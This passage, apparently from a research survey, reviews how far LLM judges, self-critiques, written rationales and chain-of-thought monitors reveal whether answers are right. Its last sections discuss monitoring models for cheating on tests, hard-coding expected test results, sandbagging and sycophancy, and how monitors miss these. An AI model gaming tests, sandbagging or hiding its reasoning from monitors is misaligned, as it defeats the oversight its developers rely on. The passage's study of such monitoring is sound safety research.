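These judges are older, and they differ widely. GPT-4o-mini's verdicts mostly follow from its scores, but for DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning, the five scores alone give almost no information about the verdict.

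The unexplained part could be noise or reflect qualities that the five criteria leave out. Some of it may come from the software, which recorded "no preference" whenever it couldn't find a verdict in the reply. Feuer and colleagues interpret the low figures as a failure to apply the rubric, which is plausible for the worst judges. When they converted the verdicts into a ranking of models, the five criteria explained 99.8% of the variation. They argue that the ranking hides the judges' inconsistency. But averaging over hundreds of requests also removes random noise in single verdicts, so the figure should be much higher even for a noisy judge, provided its scores and verdicts were both reasonable on average.

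The experiment had no independent measure of quality, so these results don't show whether the five scores add evidence about which response is better. The pair of regressions from the second section could test this, with the judge's verdict as the baseline and people's preferences as the target.

### The judge's confidence in its verdict

A judge can also state how sure it is. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2026) had 14 models choose an answer from each of the 350 pairs in JudgeBench and give a confidence from 0 to 100. Each pair has one correct answer and one that is subtly wrong. The table shows how four of the models did on verdicts in the extreme confidence band, which covers confidences above 90 or below 10. Confidences below 10 should be rare, because the judge has just chosen the answer. The last column can be calculated from the others.

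| Judge | Right overall | Verdicts in the extreme band | Right within the band | Right outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 38% | 83% | 51% |
| R1-Distill-Llama | 60% | 59% | 71% | 43% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42% | 43% | 54% | 33% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20% | 89% | 20% | 26% |

GPT-4.1's confidence is clearly useful. For a reader who knows only that this judge is right 63% of the time, learning whether a verdict is in the band removes about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about whether that verdict is right. Mistral-Nemo's confidence doesn't help identify its right verdicts. Its 20% accuracy is strange, since choosing at random between two answers would be right half the time. The errors may include something other than poor judgment, such as replies in the wrong format.

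All four judges were overconfident, but a reader with a record of past verdicts can correct for that. It is less clear whether stated confidence adds anything to other signals. Tian and colleagues also measured confidence by token probabilities and by agreement among ten repeated verdicts. They gave each measure a score that rises when the judge is highly confident more often and when more of its highly confident verdicts are right. GPT-4.1 scored 7.6 for stated confidence, 7.4 for token probabilities and 8.3 for agreement. The researchers didn't combine the three measures, so stated confidence may add no information to the other two.

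Stated confidence didn't improve the panel's verdict either. A majority vote of the judges was right on 80.0% of the pairs, and weighting each vote by the judge's confidence gave the same accuracy. Taubenfeld and colleagues had better results with weighted votes, but they weighted samples from one model, which all use the same confidence scale, and tuned the weights on graded answers. Different judges use different scales. Mistral-Nemo put 89% of its verdicts in the extreme band and GPT-4.1 only 38%, so unadjusted weights tend to favour the worse judge.

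Tian and colleagues tested a more elaborate method, in which one model saw the question, both answers, and all the judges' verdicts, confidences and written reasons, then made the decision. Qwen3-235B raised accuracy to 86.3% in this role. It overruled the majority 46 times and was right in 34 of those cases. Some of the improvement may come from its own judgment rather than from what the other judges wrote, since it also saw the question and the answers. GPT-4o received the same material but overruled the majority 118 times and was wrong in 112 of those cases, which reduced accuracy to 49.7%.

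## Can a model's critique catch its own errors?

A user with only one model can still ask it to check its own work. If its solution to a word problem contains the line 5 × 16 = 96, the critique can help by flagging the solution as wrong, locating the error in that line, or leading to a corrected solution that uses 80. A model can do well at one of these and badly at another.

### A critic for a hundred answers

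Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. It then criticises every answer and flags 60% of the wrong ones and 15% of the right ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 12 | 68 |
| Wrong answers | 12 | 8 |

Half of the 24 flags are false, but a flagged answer is still less likely to be right than an unflagged one (50% versus 89%). For a reader who knows only that the model is right on 80% of questions, the flag removes 0.11 bits of uncertainty about whether an answer is right, about as much as the high/low report in the first section. If she checked the 24 flagged answers by hand, she would find 12 of the 20 errors.

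Letting the model revise the answers it flags is riskier. Suppose it fixes 6 wrong answers and spoils 4 right ones. The number of correct answers then rises only from 80 to 82, even though the critic found 60% of the errors.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives the general formula. With a for the accuracy before revision,

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × recovery rate − a × harm rate

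The recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects (here 6 of 20, or 30%), and the harm rate is the share of right answers that it makes wrong (4 of 80, or 5%). Accuracy therefore changes by 0.2 × 0.30 − 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.02, a gain of 2 points. At these rates, a model that started at 95% accuracy would lose about 3 points, because it has few wrong answers to correct and many right answers to lose. Revision raises accuracy only if the model starts below about 86%.

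Even the gain of two answers may not be due to the critique. Critiquing and revising take extra computation, which a user could instead use to sample more answers and choose the most common one. Suppose three samples per question take as much computation as the answer, critique and revision together, and their majority answer is right on 84 questions. Sampling would then have been the better choice. A fair test of self-correction should therefore compare it with majority voting that uses the same amount of computation.

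### Spending the same tokens on new attempts

In 2024, Huang and colleagues reported that language models often did worse after trying to correct their reasoning without outside feedback. Earlier successes had often depended on using the right answers to decide when to stop revising. The 2024 paper made many researchers sceptical of self-correction, but it didn't control how much the models wrote, only the information they were given.

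Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, controlled both. Mirzaei tested small Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Mirzaei counted all of each method's tokens, including critiques, and calculated how accurate a majority vote would have been with the same number of tokens.

No method reliably beat the vote in any of the 36 comparisons, and in ten the method did reliably worse. Self-Refine, which has the model criticise and rewrite its answer three times, was 3.6 to 6.3 points less accurate than the vote in all six combinations of model and question set. In five of the six, it was exactly as accurate as a single attempt, so the rewrites either rarely changed the final answer or introduced as many errors as they corrected.

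In another comparison, each model drew eight samples and selected one as the best. Taking the most common answer among the same eight samples did better by 5 to 17 points for the two smaller models. For the 7B model, the difference was at most 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The smallest model selected the first sample about three quarters of the time, regardless of which samples had the right answer.

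A model's assessment can still usefully supplement the vote, even if it is a poor substitute for it. Mirzaei replaced the vote with the model's choice, whereas Taubenfeld and colleagues kept the vote and weighted it by P(True), which reduced the number of samples needed by nearly half.

Two comparisons with stronger models are more favourable to checking. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) tested a verifier that checks individual steps and either certifies an answer or declines to. The verifier wrote about 45,000 tokens per problem, enough for eight fresh attempts by Qwen3-14B, or 19 if the text it read is also counted. Over three runs, 92 of its 105 certified answers were right (88%), compared with 29 of 35 (83%) for eight samples, a difference of fewer than two answers in 35.

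*CoRefine* (2026) uses confidence to decide how much to refine an answer. On the 2024 AIME problems, it brought an 8B DeepSeek model to 90.0% accuracy, against 90.6% for a majority vote over 20 samples, which used five times as many tokens. But the benefit of voting levels off as samples are added, so a vote over four samples, using about as many tokens as CoRefine, might have done nearly as well. Another competition, HMMT 2025, provides stronger evidence for the method, because CoRefine was 11.7 points more accurate than the vote there with almost the same number of tokens.

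### What has changed since 2024

Newer models do improve their answers on some tasks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked five models to revise their answers without outside help. The table shows the accuracy of four of them on SAT, where the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, and on the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam.

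| Model | SAT, before and after | Humanity's Last Exam, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 35% → 65% | 9.5% → 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% → 94% | 11.0% → 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 79% → 93% | 13.5% → 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 61% → 83% | 16.5% → 23.5% |

A solution to a Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problem is hard to find but easy to check, since the model only has to go through the formula clause by clause. On these problems, revision rarely turned a right answer into a wrong one. On the exam, Claude Haiku's revised answers were right on only 23% of the questions it had first got right and 12% of those it had first got wrong, so whether a revised answer was right depended little on whether the first one was.

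Stav and colleagues didn't compare revision with repeated sampling, so some of the gains may come just from having a second attempt. A vote would be a poor control for SAT, because a formula can have many solutions. A better control would be to draw several samples and test them with an ordinary program, since that test is exact and takes almost no compute.

Zhang's results for 29 open models are less encouraging. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage), 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, which tests whether a causal claim follows from correlations. A separate comparison on BoolQ found that all five revision prompts tested lowered average accuracy, and prompts that pushed the model harder to change its answer mostly caused larger drops.

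Some of the gains are suspicious too. Llama 3.1 8B went from 17% to 43% on GSM8K after a second pass, but Mirzaei's 1.5B model got 70% in a single attempt. Llama's first prompt probably gave it too little room to reason, and the second pass made up for that.

Zhang also trained classifiers to decide from the first answer, including its confidence, whether to revise it. Qwen2.5-7B was right on 80.8% of the BoolQ questions if it kept every answer, 72.3% if it revised every answer, and 86.0% if the classifier decided which to revise. The first answer evidently contained information here about which revisions would help. On Corr2Cause, however, the classifier left Qwen3-Coder-30B at 56%, while revising every answer would have given 84%. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the surviving records don't rule out that the test data was used in tuning the classifiers.

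### Locating the fault

*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) studied flagging errors and locating them separately, using eight open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. Each model wrote its solution one step at a time. If a check flagged the result, the model named the first wrong step and started again from the step before it.

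This procedure improved accuracy by 20% to 40% when wrong answers were flagged using the answer key. Much of the improvement could come from the key, because using it also stops the process as soon as the model reaches the right answer. Drawing fresh samples until one matches the key would also improve accuracy.

When models had reasoned in separate steps, most restarted from before the first error 60% to 80% of the time, compared with 30% to 45% when they had reasoned in continuous text. Restarts from before that error were two to four times as likely to reach the right answer as restarts that kept it. The location of the first error was based on the judgments of three other models, which all chose the same step in only 51% of cases.

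When the models flagged their own answers, errors in flagging undid most of this benefit. The researchers compared a single check with three rules for combining nine checks.

| When the model revises | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers left alone | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check objects | 68% | 67% | 10.9% | 6.2% |
| Any of nine objects | 95% | 31% | 21.4% | 8.1% |
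| Most of nine object | 70% | 70% | 12.7% | 6.3% |
| All nine object | 35% | 95% | 6.0% | 3.5% |

Repeating the check mostly changed how cautious the model was, not how well it distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. The last two columns are shares of different groups, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the net effect. According to Zhang's formula, revising after one check lowers the accuracy of any model whose initial accuracy is above 36%.

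Self-checking also got worse over repeated rounds. In later rounds, models flagged more of their wrong answers but accepted far fewer of their right ones. Part of this is probably a selection effect, because the right answers a model easily recognises pass the first check and only those it misjudges reach later rounds.

When a model flagged its answer as wrong but couldn't name a wrong step, revision made 51% of the initially correct answers wrong. When the model still objected after the last permitted round, the figure was 77%. Samanta and colleagues therefore treated both situations as signals to return to the first answer, and self-correction then produced a small net gain for most models.

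The four open models in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) solved fewer than 40% of the problems they had got wrong, even when the experimenters pointed out where the error was. Restarting from a well-chosen point can still reduce how much text a model has to generate. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) presents a method that learns where to redirect the reasoning and compares it with Reflexion, in which a model reflects on its attempt and rewrites it from the beginning. When both methods had twice the usual budget, their scores on Qwen3-4B were within a point of each other, but the learned method kept a clear lead on Qwen3-8B.

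### Do better models correct fewer errors?

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) tested three older models on 500 of the harder GSM8K problems, then asked them to correct their wrong answers.

| Model | Errors | Flagged | Corrected | Corrected with its own guess at the location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 57% | 17% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5 | 168 | 82% | 27% | 15% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10% | 29% | 13% |

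The most accurate model, DeepSeek, corrected the smallest share of its errors. Li calls this the accuracy–correction paradox and suggests that strong models make deeper errors, such as misreading the problem, while weak ones make more arithmetic slips. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is limited. DeepSeek corrected 5 of 30 errors, which is compatible with a true rate from 6% to 35%, and the models themselves classified the types of error.

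Zhang's formula gives a simpler reason why strong models may gain less from revision.

The experiment shows more clearly that flagging and repairing errors are separate abilities. Claude flagged only 10% of its errors but corrected 29%, so it must have corrected many by solving the problem again without flagging a fault. GPT-3.5 flagged 82%, but this may overstate how well it detects errors, because Li tested only wrong answers and a model that objected to every answer would score 100%. DeepSeek corrected 8 errors with hints about their location and 5 without, although Li concludes that the hints hurt all three models.

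### Accepting one's own errors

The belief that caused a mistake can also lead a model to accept it, as an earlier section suggested. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models are especially likely to accept their own errors, using six open models that can read images, with roughly four to eight billion parameters, and five question sets about medical images.

The models were generally poor at checking their own answers. On average, they accepted about 84% of their right answers but also more than 70% of their wrong ones. When 41% of the answers are right, the model's verdict removes only about 0.01 bits of uncertainty about whether an answer is right.

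To test whether it mattered which model had made an error, the researchers collected 20,394 wrong answers and had every model judge each one in a new conversation that didn't reveal which model had answered. This produced 122,364 verdicts. Because all the answers were wrong, any verdict that accepted one was a mistake.

Comparing raw acceptance rates would be misleading, because some models accept almost anything and some models' errors are more convincing. Jin and colleagues therefore fitted a logistic regression with several terms:

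log odds of acceptance = verifier + generator + dataset + own answer + question effects

The verifier term measures how lenient a model is as a verifier, and the generator term measures how convincing a model's errors are to verifiers in general. The question effects are random terms, which makes this a mixed-effects model. They account for questions that mislead all the verifiers and questions that mislead a particular one. The "own answer" term applies only when a verifier is judging its own error, so it measures any effect of this that the other terms don't explain.

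All six models were more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors. The odds of acceptance were between 2.3 (Lingshu) and 8.5 (MedGemma) times as high. A verifier that accepts 70% of other models' errors would accept 84% of its own at the low end of that range and 95% at the high end.

The models also favoured their own right answers. In a smaller experiment with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, a model's own answers had an advantage of about 10 percentage points when they were right and 18 when they were wrong. More than half of the advantage for wrong answers could therefore be a general preference for the model's own answers. The extra 7 points for wrong answers is an average across models, and it falls to about 3 without Gemma 4.

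These results can be explained without assuming that the model prefers its own style, because whatever caused the original error remains when the earlier answer is hidden. When the researchers hid that answer and asked the model to solve the problem again, 79% of the new answers repeated the error or were compatible with it. By another count, 8% were right.

When the models used the verdicts as feedback, average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6% over five rounds of answering and checking. Depending on the dataset, 67% to 96% of initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end and accepted by the verifier.

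### Another model as reviewer

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested a wider range of tasks, with 37 models and nine benchmarks. They measured the value of a verifier by its gain:

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

For the hundred answers above, this measure is 68/76 − 80/100, or 9.5 percentage points. It estimates how much accuracy would improve if the solver kept trying until the verifier accepted an answer. This assumes that new attempts differ, because a solver that always repeats its mistake gains nothing from retrying. In tests with up to ten attempts, the measure predicted the actual improvement well.

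Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from another model family. Part of this difference may be due to room for improvement, since a strong model's own answers are mostly right already, while many of the answers it checks from other families come from weaker models.

More direct evidence comes from pairs of models from different families. When the two models wrote similar solutions, the verifier accepted more wrong answers and its gain was smaller. This is consistent with the shared errors among judges described in the previous section.

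Gains were also larger for Sudoku, logical formulas and school mathematics than for general knowledge and science questions. A completed Sudoku grid is much easier to check than to produce, but a model checking who was the third president needs the same fact it needed to answer the question. Gains were also smaller for matrix multiplication, which had no comparable shortcut for checking in this experiment.

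*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared reviewers on longer documents. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 documents in Korean (code, tutorials and talk scripts), and Song had it plant five errors in each. The reviewers were Claude itself in a new conversation, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models. Song scored them by F1, which combines the share of planted errors a reviewer found with the share of its objections that matched a planted error.

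GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 32% and Claude had 29%, which is not a significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap model, scored between 24% and 27%. So a different model is not necessarily a better reviewer.

The value of a second review depended on which model wrote it. One Claude review found 56 of the 150 errors. Adding a second Claude review raised the total to 64 (43%), while adding a GPT-5.4 review instead raised it to 85 (57%). But on the 29 documents where Song could compare them, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52% of the errors and the mixed pair found 57%. That difference could be due to chance, so GPT-5.4's ability may have mattered more than its being a different model.

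Claude's three reviews also varied widely, finding 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the comparison above begins with the best of them. A program decided which objections matched a planted error, and it may have missed some of Claude's because many of Claude's reviews were in English while the list of errors was in Korean. Song matched the number of reviews but not the amount of computation.

Another reason not to treat this as a test of whether Claude can catch its own errors is that Claude planted these errors on request, so they need not be errors it would otherwise make. A model that wrongly learned that Monroe was the third president will probably miss that mistake when reviewing its own text, but it may easily spot a false date it inserted deliberately in another conversation.

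### Where a critique gets new information

The clearest source of new information is an outside test, such as running a program, substituting a solution into an equation or looking up a fact. Jin and colleagues tried a simple version in which models judged claims about whether a marked area was left or right of the middle of an image, or above or below it. The models were correct in 48% of attempts with no extra fact, 44% with a true but irrelevant coordinate, and 57% with the coordinate that settled the question. The relevant coordinate helped, but the models often failed to use it.

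They also built a procedure that makes a model look for such evidence itself. The model answers the question again without seeing its first answer, turns any disagreement into a specific question about the image, and answers that question without seeing either answer. This reduced the acceptance of wrong answers from 73% to 40%, but it also reduced the acceptance of right ones from 84% to 62%. Much of the change was therefore a general drop in acceptance.

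A fresh context seems to change what a model says more than what it can work out. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B reached the right answer 61% of the time when an error came from outside and 15% when it appeared in the model's own response. Adding the word "Wait" to the response raised the 15% to 44%. In *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), Chen, Su and colleagues inserted false claims such as 5 × 16 = 96 into a model's reasoning and asked it to check its work. Llama 3.3 70B never explicitly rejected the false claim in 30 mathematics problems. When the researchers repeated the claim word for word as a stored memory, the model explicitly rejected it 87% of the time.

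Repeating the claim also shows the model where to look, so the label isn't the only thing that changed. In a follow-up with Qwen2.5-72B, Chen and colleagues found that setting the claim apart and changing its label each contributed to the effect. Neither led to more correct final answers, because the models had often worked around the false claim without mentioning it. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek's R1 models also do this. In 55% to 78% of problems with a planted error, they left the error in their reasoning but still gave the correct final answer. They openly corrected it in fewer than 6%. The absence of a critique therefore isn't evidence that the model failed to notice a mistake.

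A new conversation may help less in real work than these experiments suggest. In Song's study, Claude's F1 was 28.6% in a new conversation and 27.1% in the one where it had written the documents, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

More reasoning can uncover a contradiction that the first attempt missed. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) examined 70 successful corrections by four Qwen models that had no special reasoning training. Of these corrections, 65 followed a visible problem such as a contradiction or a failed check. Newer reasoning models already look for such problems while they answer. Lu and colleagues found phrases like "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek-R1's, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. They suggest this is why a separate self-check adds so little for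 the newer models.

Training can help a model use information it has but doesn't act on. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports that the internal assessment a model stores just after answering, which Kumaran and colleagues had linked to stated confidence, also predicts which errors the model can correct. None of the outward signals the researchers tested could predict this. Mirzaei cites a study in which a 7B model trained to verify its own answers beat a majority vote. Mirzaei's own 7B model, without that training, only came close to matching a majority vote.

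## Does a written rationale tell a reader more than the answer?

A rationale gives reasons for an answer. One way to score a rationale is to check how well a reader can guess the answer from it. By that standard, "The answer is B because B is correct" gets a perfect score, even though it gives no reason for choosing B. This problem is called label leakage, because the rationale restates the answer (the label).

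### Subtracting an empty rationale

REV, a measure that Chen and colleagues based on usable information, compares each rationale with a vacuous one that only combines the question and answer into a statement. For the question "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?" and the answer "refrigerator", the vacuous rationale is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator."

The researchers train two evaluators to predict the label y. One, g′, sees only the vacuous rationale b. The other, g, also sees the real rationale r. The score of a single rationale is

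REV = log g[r, b](y) − log g′[b](y)

Suppose that g′ gives "refrigerator" a probability of 0.5. With logarithms to base 2, three possible rationales would then score as follows:

| Rationale | Probability of "refrigerator" from g | REV (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms spoil more slowly in the cold. | 0.8 | log₂ (0.8 / 0.5) = 0.68 |
| Mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator. | 0.5 | log₂ (0.5 / 0.5) = 0 |
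| Mushrooms grow in damp soil. | 0.1 | log₂ (0.1 / 0.5) = −2.32 |

The first rationale adds a reason, the second adds nothing, and the third supports a different answer. The average over many rationales estimates how much usable information they add beyond what vacuous ones provide.

Chen and colleagues tested REV on ECQA, a set of common-sense questions with rationales written by people. Two older measures, both based on how much a rationale improves an evaluator's accuracy, gave vacuous rationales high scores, while REV gave them low scores. All three ranked the human rationales highest.

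Chen and colleagues point out that a rationale for a wrong answer can get a positive score if it supports that answer with new information. The first section's false rationale for "James Monroe", that he directly succeeded John Adams, would probably score well.

### Removing the leak

*RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) identifies a weakness in REV's baseline. The vacuous rationale contains the answer, so the first evaluator, g′, may already give the label a probability close to 1. If g′ gives "refrigerator" a probability of 0.99, even the best possible rationale can score only about 0.01 bits.

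Their own method uses the question alone as the baseline and tries to make the evaluator ignore leaked words. It has three steps:

1. A small, simple model learns to predict the label from the rationale. It is too weak to follow an argument, so the words it relies on are probably leaks.
2. A second model rewrites those words to suit each possible label and leaves most of the rest alone. A rationale that ends with "The answer is True" gets a copy that ends with "The answer is False", but the researchers keep the original label for both.
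3. The evaluator trains on all the copies, with a penalty if the best way to predict the label differs between the original and rewritten sets. The rewritten words no longer go with the label, so the evaluator learns to disregard them.

The score is the average log-probability of the label given the question and the rationale, minus the average given the question alone.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that take several steps to answer. One asks whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, and its human rationale lists facts such as "People can ride horses." They also made three leaky versions of each rationale. The columns use different scales, so values can be compared only within a column.

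| Rationale | RORA | REV | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written facts | 0.115 | −0.038 | 0.138 |
| The same facts plus "The answer is True" | 0.119 | 0.145 | 0.406 |
| Question and answer as a statement | 0.043 | −0.005 | 0.376 |
| "The answer is True" alone | 0.038 | 0.147 | 0.406 |

REV ranked the bare leak above the facts, the mistake it was meant to prevent. RORA gave the facts almost the same score with and without the leak, and gave the empty rationales about a third of that score. When the researchers switched off the steps that handle leaks, the bare leak scored 0.673. An evenly balanced true-or-false label contains 0.693 nats of information, so the leak provided nearly all of it.

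RORA also scored rationales by four older language models. It ranked GPT-4 first, then GPT-3.5, Llama 2 7B and Flan-T5, as human raters did. But the plain gain in accuracy produced the same order, so this comparison doesn't show that removing leaks was necessary. The correction did lower GPT-4's score from 0.501 to 0.283, although some of that drop may have come from removing genuine reasoning that the method mistook for a leak. Scores also depend heavily on the evaluator model. Switching to DeBERTa raised the score of the human-written facts from 0.115 to 0.381.

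Neither measure shows whether a reader should believe an answer. In the test of the four models, the researchers supplied the answers and asked only for rationales. A test of whether rationales help identify right answers would measure how much they improve predictions of correctness over a baseline that includes the question and the answer. Leakage would not distort the result, because a rationale that only restates the answer would add nothing to that baseline. Xiao and colleagues came close to this test in their experiment with full responses, described earlier, and found a modest gain.

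### Reading the reasoning that comes first

In Chen and colleagues' tests, rationales that a model wrote after its answer got higher REV scores than those it wrote before. The higher scores are not strong evidence in their favor, because a model that has already answered can choose reasons to fit. Reasoning written before the answer can influence that answer, so it may show how the model reached it.

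OpenAI tested how much such reasoning reveals in *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from December 2025 that later appeared at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. A second model, the monitor, reads what the first one wrote and predicts some property of its behaviour. The target is usually something other than correctness, such as whether the model cheated or followed a hint. The suite contains 13 evaluations, which OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) divides into three kinds:

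- In an intervention evaluation, the researchers change something in the model's situation, for example by adding a hint to the prompt. The monitor has to detect that the change affected the answer.
- A process evaluation uses problems that can be solved in only a few ways, which human experts have listed. The monitor has to tell which steps the model took.
- An outcome-property evaluation concerns something that the researchers can check in the output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. The monitor has to predict it.

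The main metric is called g-mean². *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), which uses it to follow models through training, defines it as

g-mean² = sensitivity × specificity

Sensitivity is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of the other cases that it leaves unflagged. The critic in the previous section flagged 60% of the wrong answers and left 85% of the right ones unflagged, so its score would be 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.51. A monitor that flags everything scores zero, but one that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25, so a low positive score is little evidence that a monitor can detect the property.

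The metric also doesn't account for how common the property is. If a model cheats in one case in a hundred, a monitor with the critic's error rates still scores 0.51, but 96% of its flags are false alarms. A user who has to investigate every flag also needs to know the base rate.

OpenAI found that in almost every setting, monitors that read a model's reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only its actions and final outputs. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. The reasoning was much less revealing on Scruples, which tests for sycophancy, such as changing an answer to please the user.

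Comparing the two monitors doesn't directly show what the reasoning adds to the output, because separate scores don't show how much the information overlaps (see the first section). OpenAI came closer with o4-mini by also testing a monitor that had access to everything. Access to the reasoning improved the monitor's predictions and made extra thinking by the monitor more useful, apparently because more computing time doesn't help much when the output is uninformative.

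A rationale can be useful without being a complete account of what the model did. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, give the example of a model that leaves out the step 2 × 2 = 4 when it writes out a long multiplication. The written reasoning is not entirely faithful to the computation, but a monitor can still follow it by filling in that step. They therefore measure prediction rather than faithfulness, which they consider too strict a requirement and perhaps impossible to measure.

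### Which answers did the hint cause?

In an intervention evaluation, nobody knows in which runs the hint made the difference. Suppose a model answers a question 30 times without a hint and gives a certain wrong answer 6 times. With a hint towards that answer, it gives it 24 times out of 30. The total effect of the hint is

TE = 24/30 − 6/30 = 0.6

and its share of the hinted answers is TE / (24/30) = 0.75. At least 18 of the 24 answers are therefore due to the hint, while the other 6 might have occurred anyway. The metric accordingly gives the monitor full marks for sensitivity if it flags 18 of the 24, whichever they are. Some of those flags may be on the wrong runs.

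*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) makes the general objection that the metric uses observed outcomes to measure something counterfactual. A hint caused an answer only if the model would have answered differently without it. This definition excludes cases where a hint appears in the reasoning but did not change the answer.

The test is too easy when the hint has a small effect. If the hinted answer came up 9 times without the hint and 10 times with it, the hint would account for one answer in ten. A monitor that flagged only one run would then get the maximum sensitivity score.

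The other two kinds of evaluation also have problems. If a model solves a problem in a valid way that the experts didn't think of, a monitor that describes the solution correctly will seem to have failed. And when the model gets a problem wrong, nobody can tell which of the listed methods it tried, so process evaluations measure sensitivity but not specificity.

The outcome-property evaluations are closest to what a user wants to know, but they depend on correct labels. Some use coding tasks with limits on length or running time, scaled down from a reference solution, that are meant to be impossible to meet, so any program that passes is assumed to have cheated. But a capable model can sometimes meet such a limit without cheating, and a monitor that correctly reports no cheating is then scored as wrong. A limit can also be so absurd that the model treats it as a typo and changes it, which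 not everyone would call cheating.

### OpenAI's correction for noise

The original analysis of the intervention evaluations kept every question on which the hint had a positive measured effect. But with 30 runs per condition, a hint that does nothing will appear to have a positive effect by chance nearly half the time. On those questions, the monitor is expected to detect an influence that doesn't exist.

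In an example from Guan and colleagues, the monitor's score on an evaluation of sandbagging, i.e. deliberately doing badly, fell late in training. This is more likely because the model had mostly stopped sandbagging than because it had learned to conceal it. Many of its remaining wrong answers weren't the ones the hint pointed to, so they were probably ordinary mistakes.

An obvious remedy is to keep only questions where the effect is large compared with its standard error. But if the researchers then score the monitor on the same runs, they have selected questions on which chance exaggerated the effect. Guan and colleagues therefore split the runs:

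1. They assign 60% of the runs in each condition, i.e. 18 of 30, to a selection set and the rest to an estimation set.
2. They keep a question if the effect in the selection set is more than 1.96 times its standard error.
3. They compute the monitor's score from the estimation set, provided that the effect is positive there too.

Luck in the first set can no longer inflate the effect in the second. From about step 600 of the training run onward, fewer than 10% of the sandbagging questions remained after this filter, which left too little sandbagging to measure. The evaluation therefore no longer reports a score for that period, and the apparent decline disappears.

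The filter also discards most weak but real effects. If a hint raises the frequency of an answer from 20% to 30%, the question passes the filter only about 12% of the time. The scores thus describe how well reasoning reveals strong influences. The surviving questions also differ from model to model, so it is risky to compare two models' scores even on the same evaluation.

### A gain over the prompt is not a gain over the answer

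Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, derive a limit on what the reasoning can contribute. Write X for the prompt, Z for the reasoning, O for the output and Y for the property that the monitor predicts. The uplift δ is the accuracy of the best possible monitor that sees the prompt and the reasoning, minus the accuracy of the best one that sees only the prompt. They prove that

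0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 × I(Y; Z | X))

with the information in natural units. If the reasoning contains no information about Y beyond the prompt, the uplift is zero.

The upper limit is very loose. The same inequality applies to the high/low report from the first section, with the answer taking the place of the prompt. The report's 0.104 bits equal 0.072 nats, so the inequality allows accuracy in telling right answers from wrong ones to improve by up to 38 percentage points. It actually improved by 3 points, from 70% to 73%.

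The baseline matters more here than the formula. Anwar and colleagues assume that Y depends only on the output and possibly the prompt, as it does when the question is whether a program cheats on its tests. Under that assumption, a reader who has both of these has nothing left to learn from the reasoning:

I(Y; Z | X, O) = 0

Suppose a model writes a general solution to a programming task half the time, and otherwise writes a program that stores the expected test results and returns them. Suppose its reasoning always reveals which it is about to do. A monitor that sees only the prompt can predict which program the model will write with 50% accuracy, and seeing the reasoning raises that to 100%. The reasoning therefore adds one bit of information to the prompt. But anyone who can read the program will see the stored test results, so the reasoning adds nothing for them.

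Real programs can be long, and readers can miss the cheating in them. Suppose a reader spots 60% of the cheating programs and never flags one that doesn't cheat. The reasoning then adds 0.60 bits per program to what she learned from reading the program. This is usable information, as described in the first section, and it probably explains much of the advantage that OpenAI found in its outcome-property evaluations. Similarly, when the reader is judging correctness, a rationale can only save her work, like the critique in the first section.

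In the intervention evaluations, two identical answers can have different causes, and even an ideal reader could not tell whether a hint produced an answer from its text alone. The reasoning can therefore add information about the cause.

Anwar and colleagues distinguish two ways a monitor can fail to use the information. It may misjudge what the model will do after reasoning in a certain way, which they call the information gap. Or it may fail to recognise the property it is looking for even when it knows the output, which they call elicitation error. They expect elicitation error to be more common with current models. Using a model to monitor itself removes the information gap, but does not make the model better at recognising cheating.

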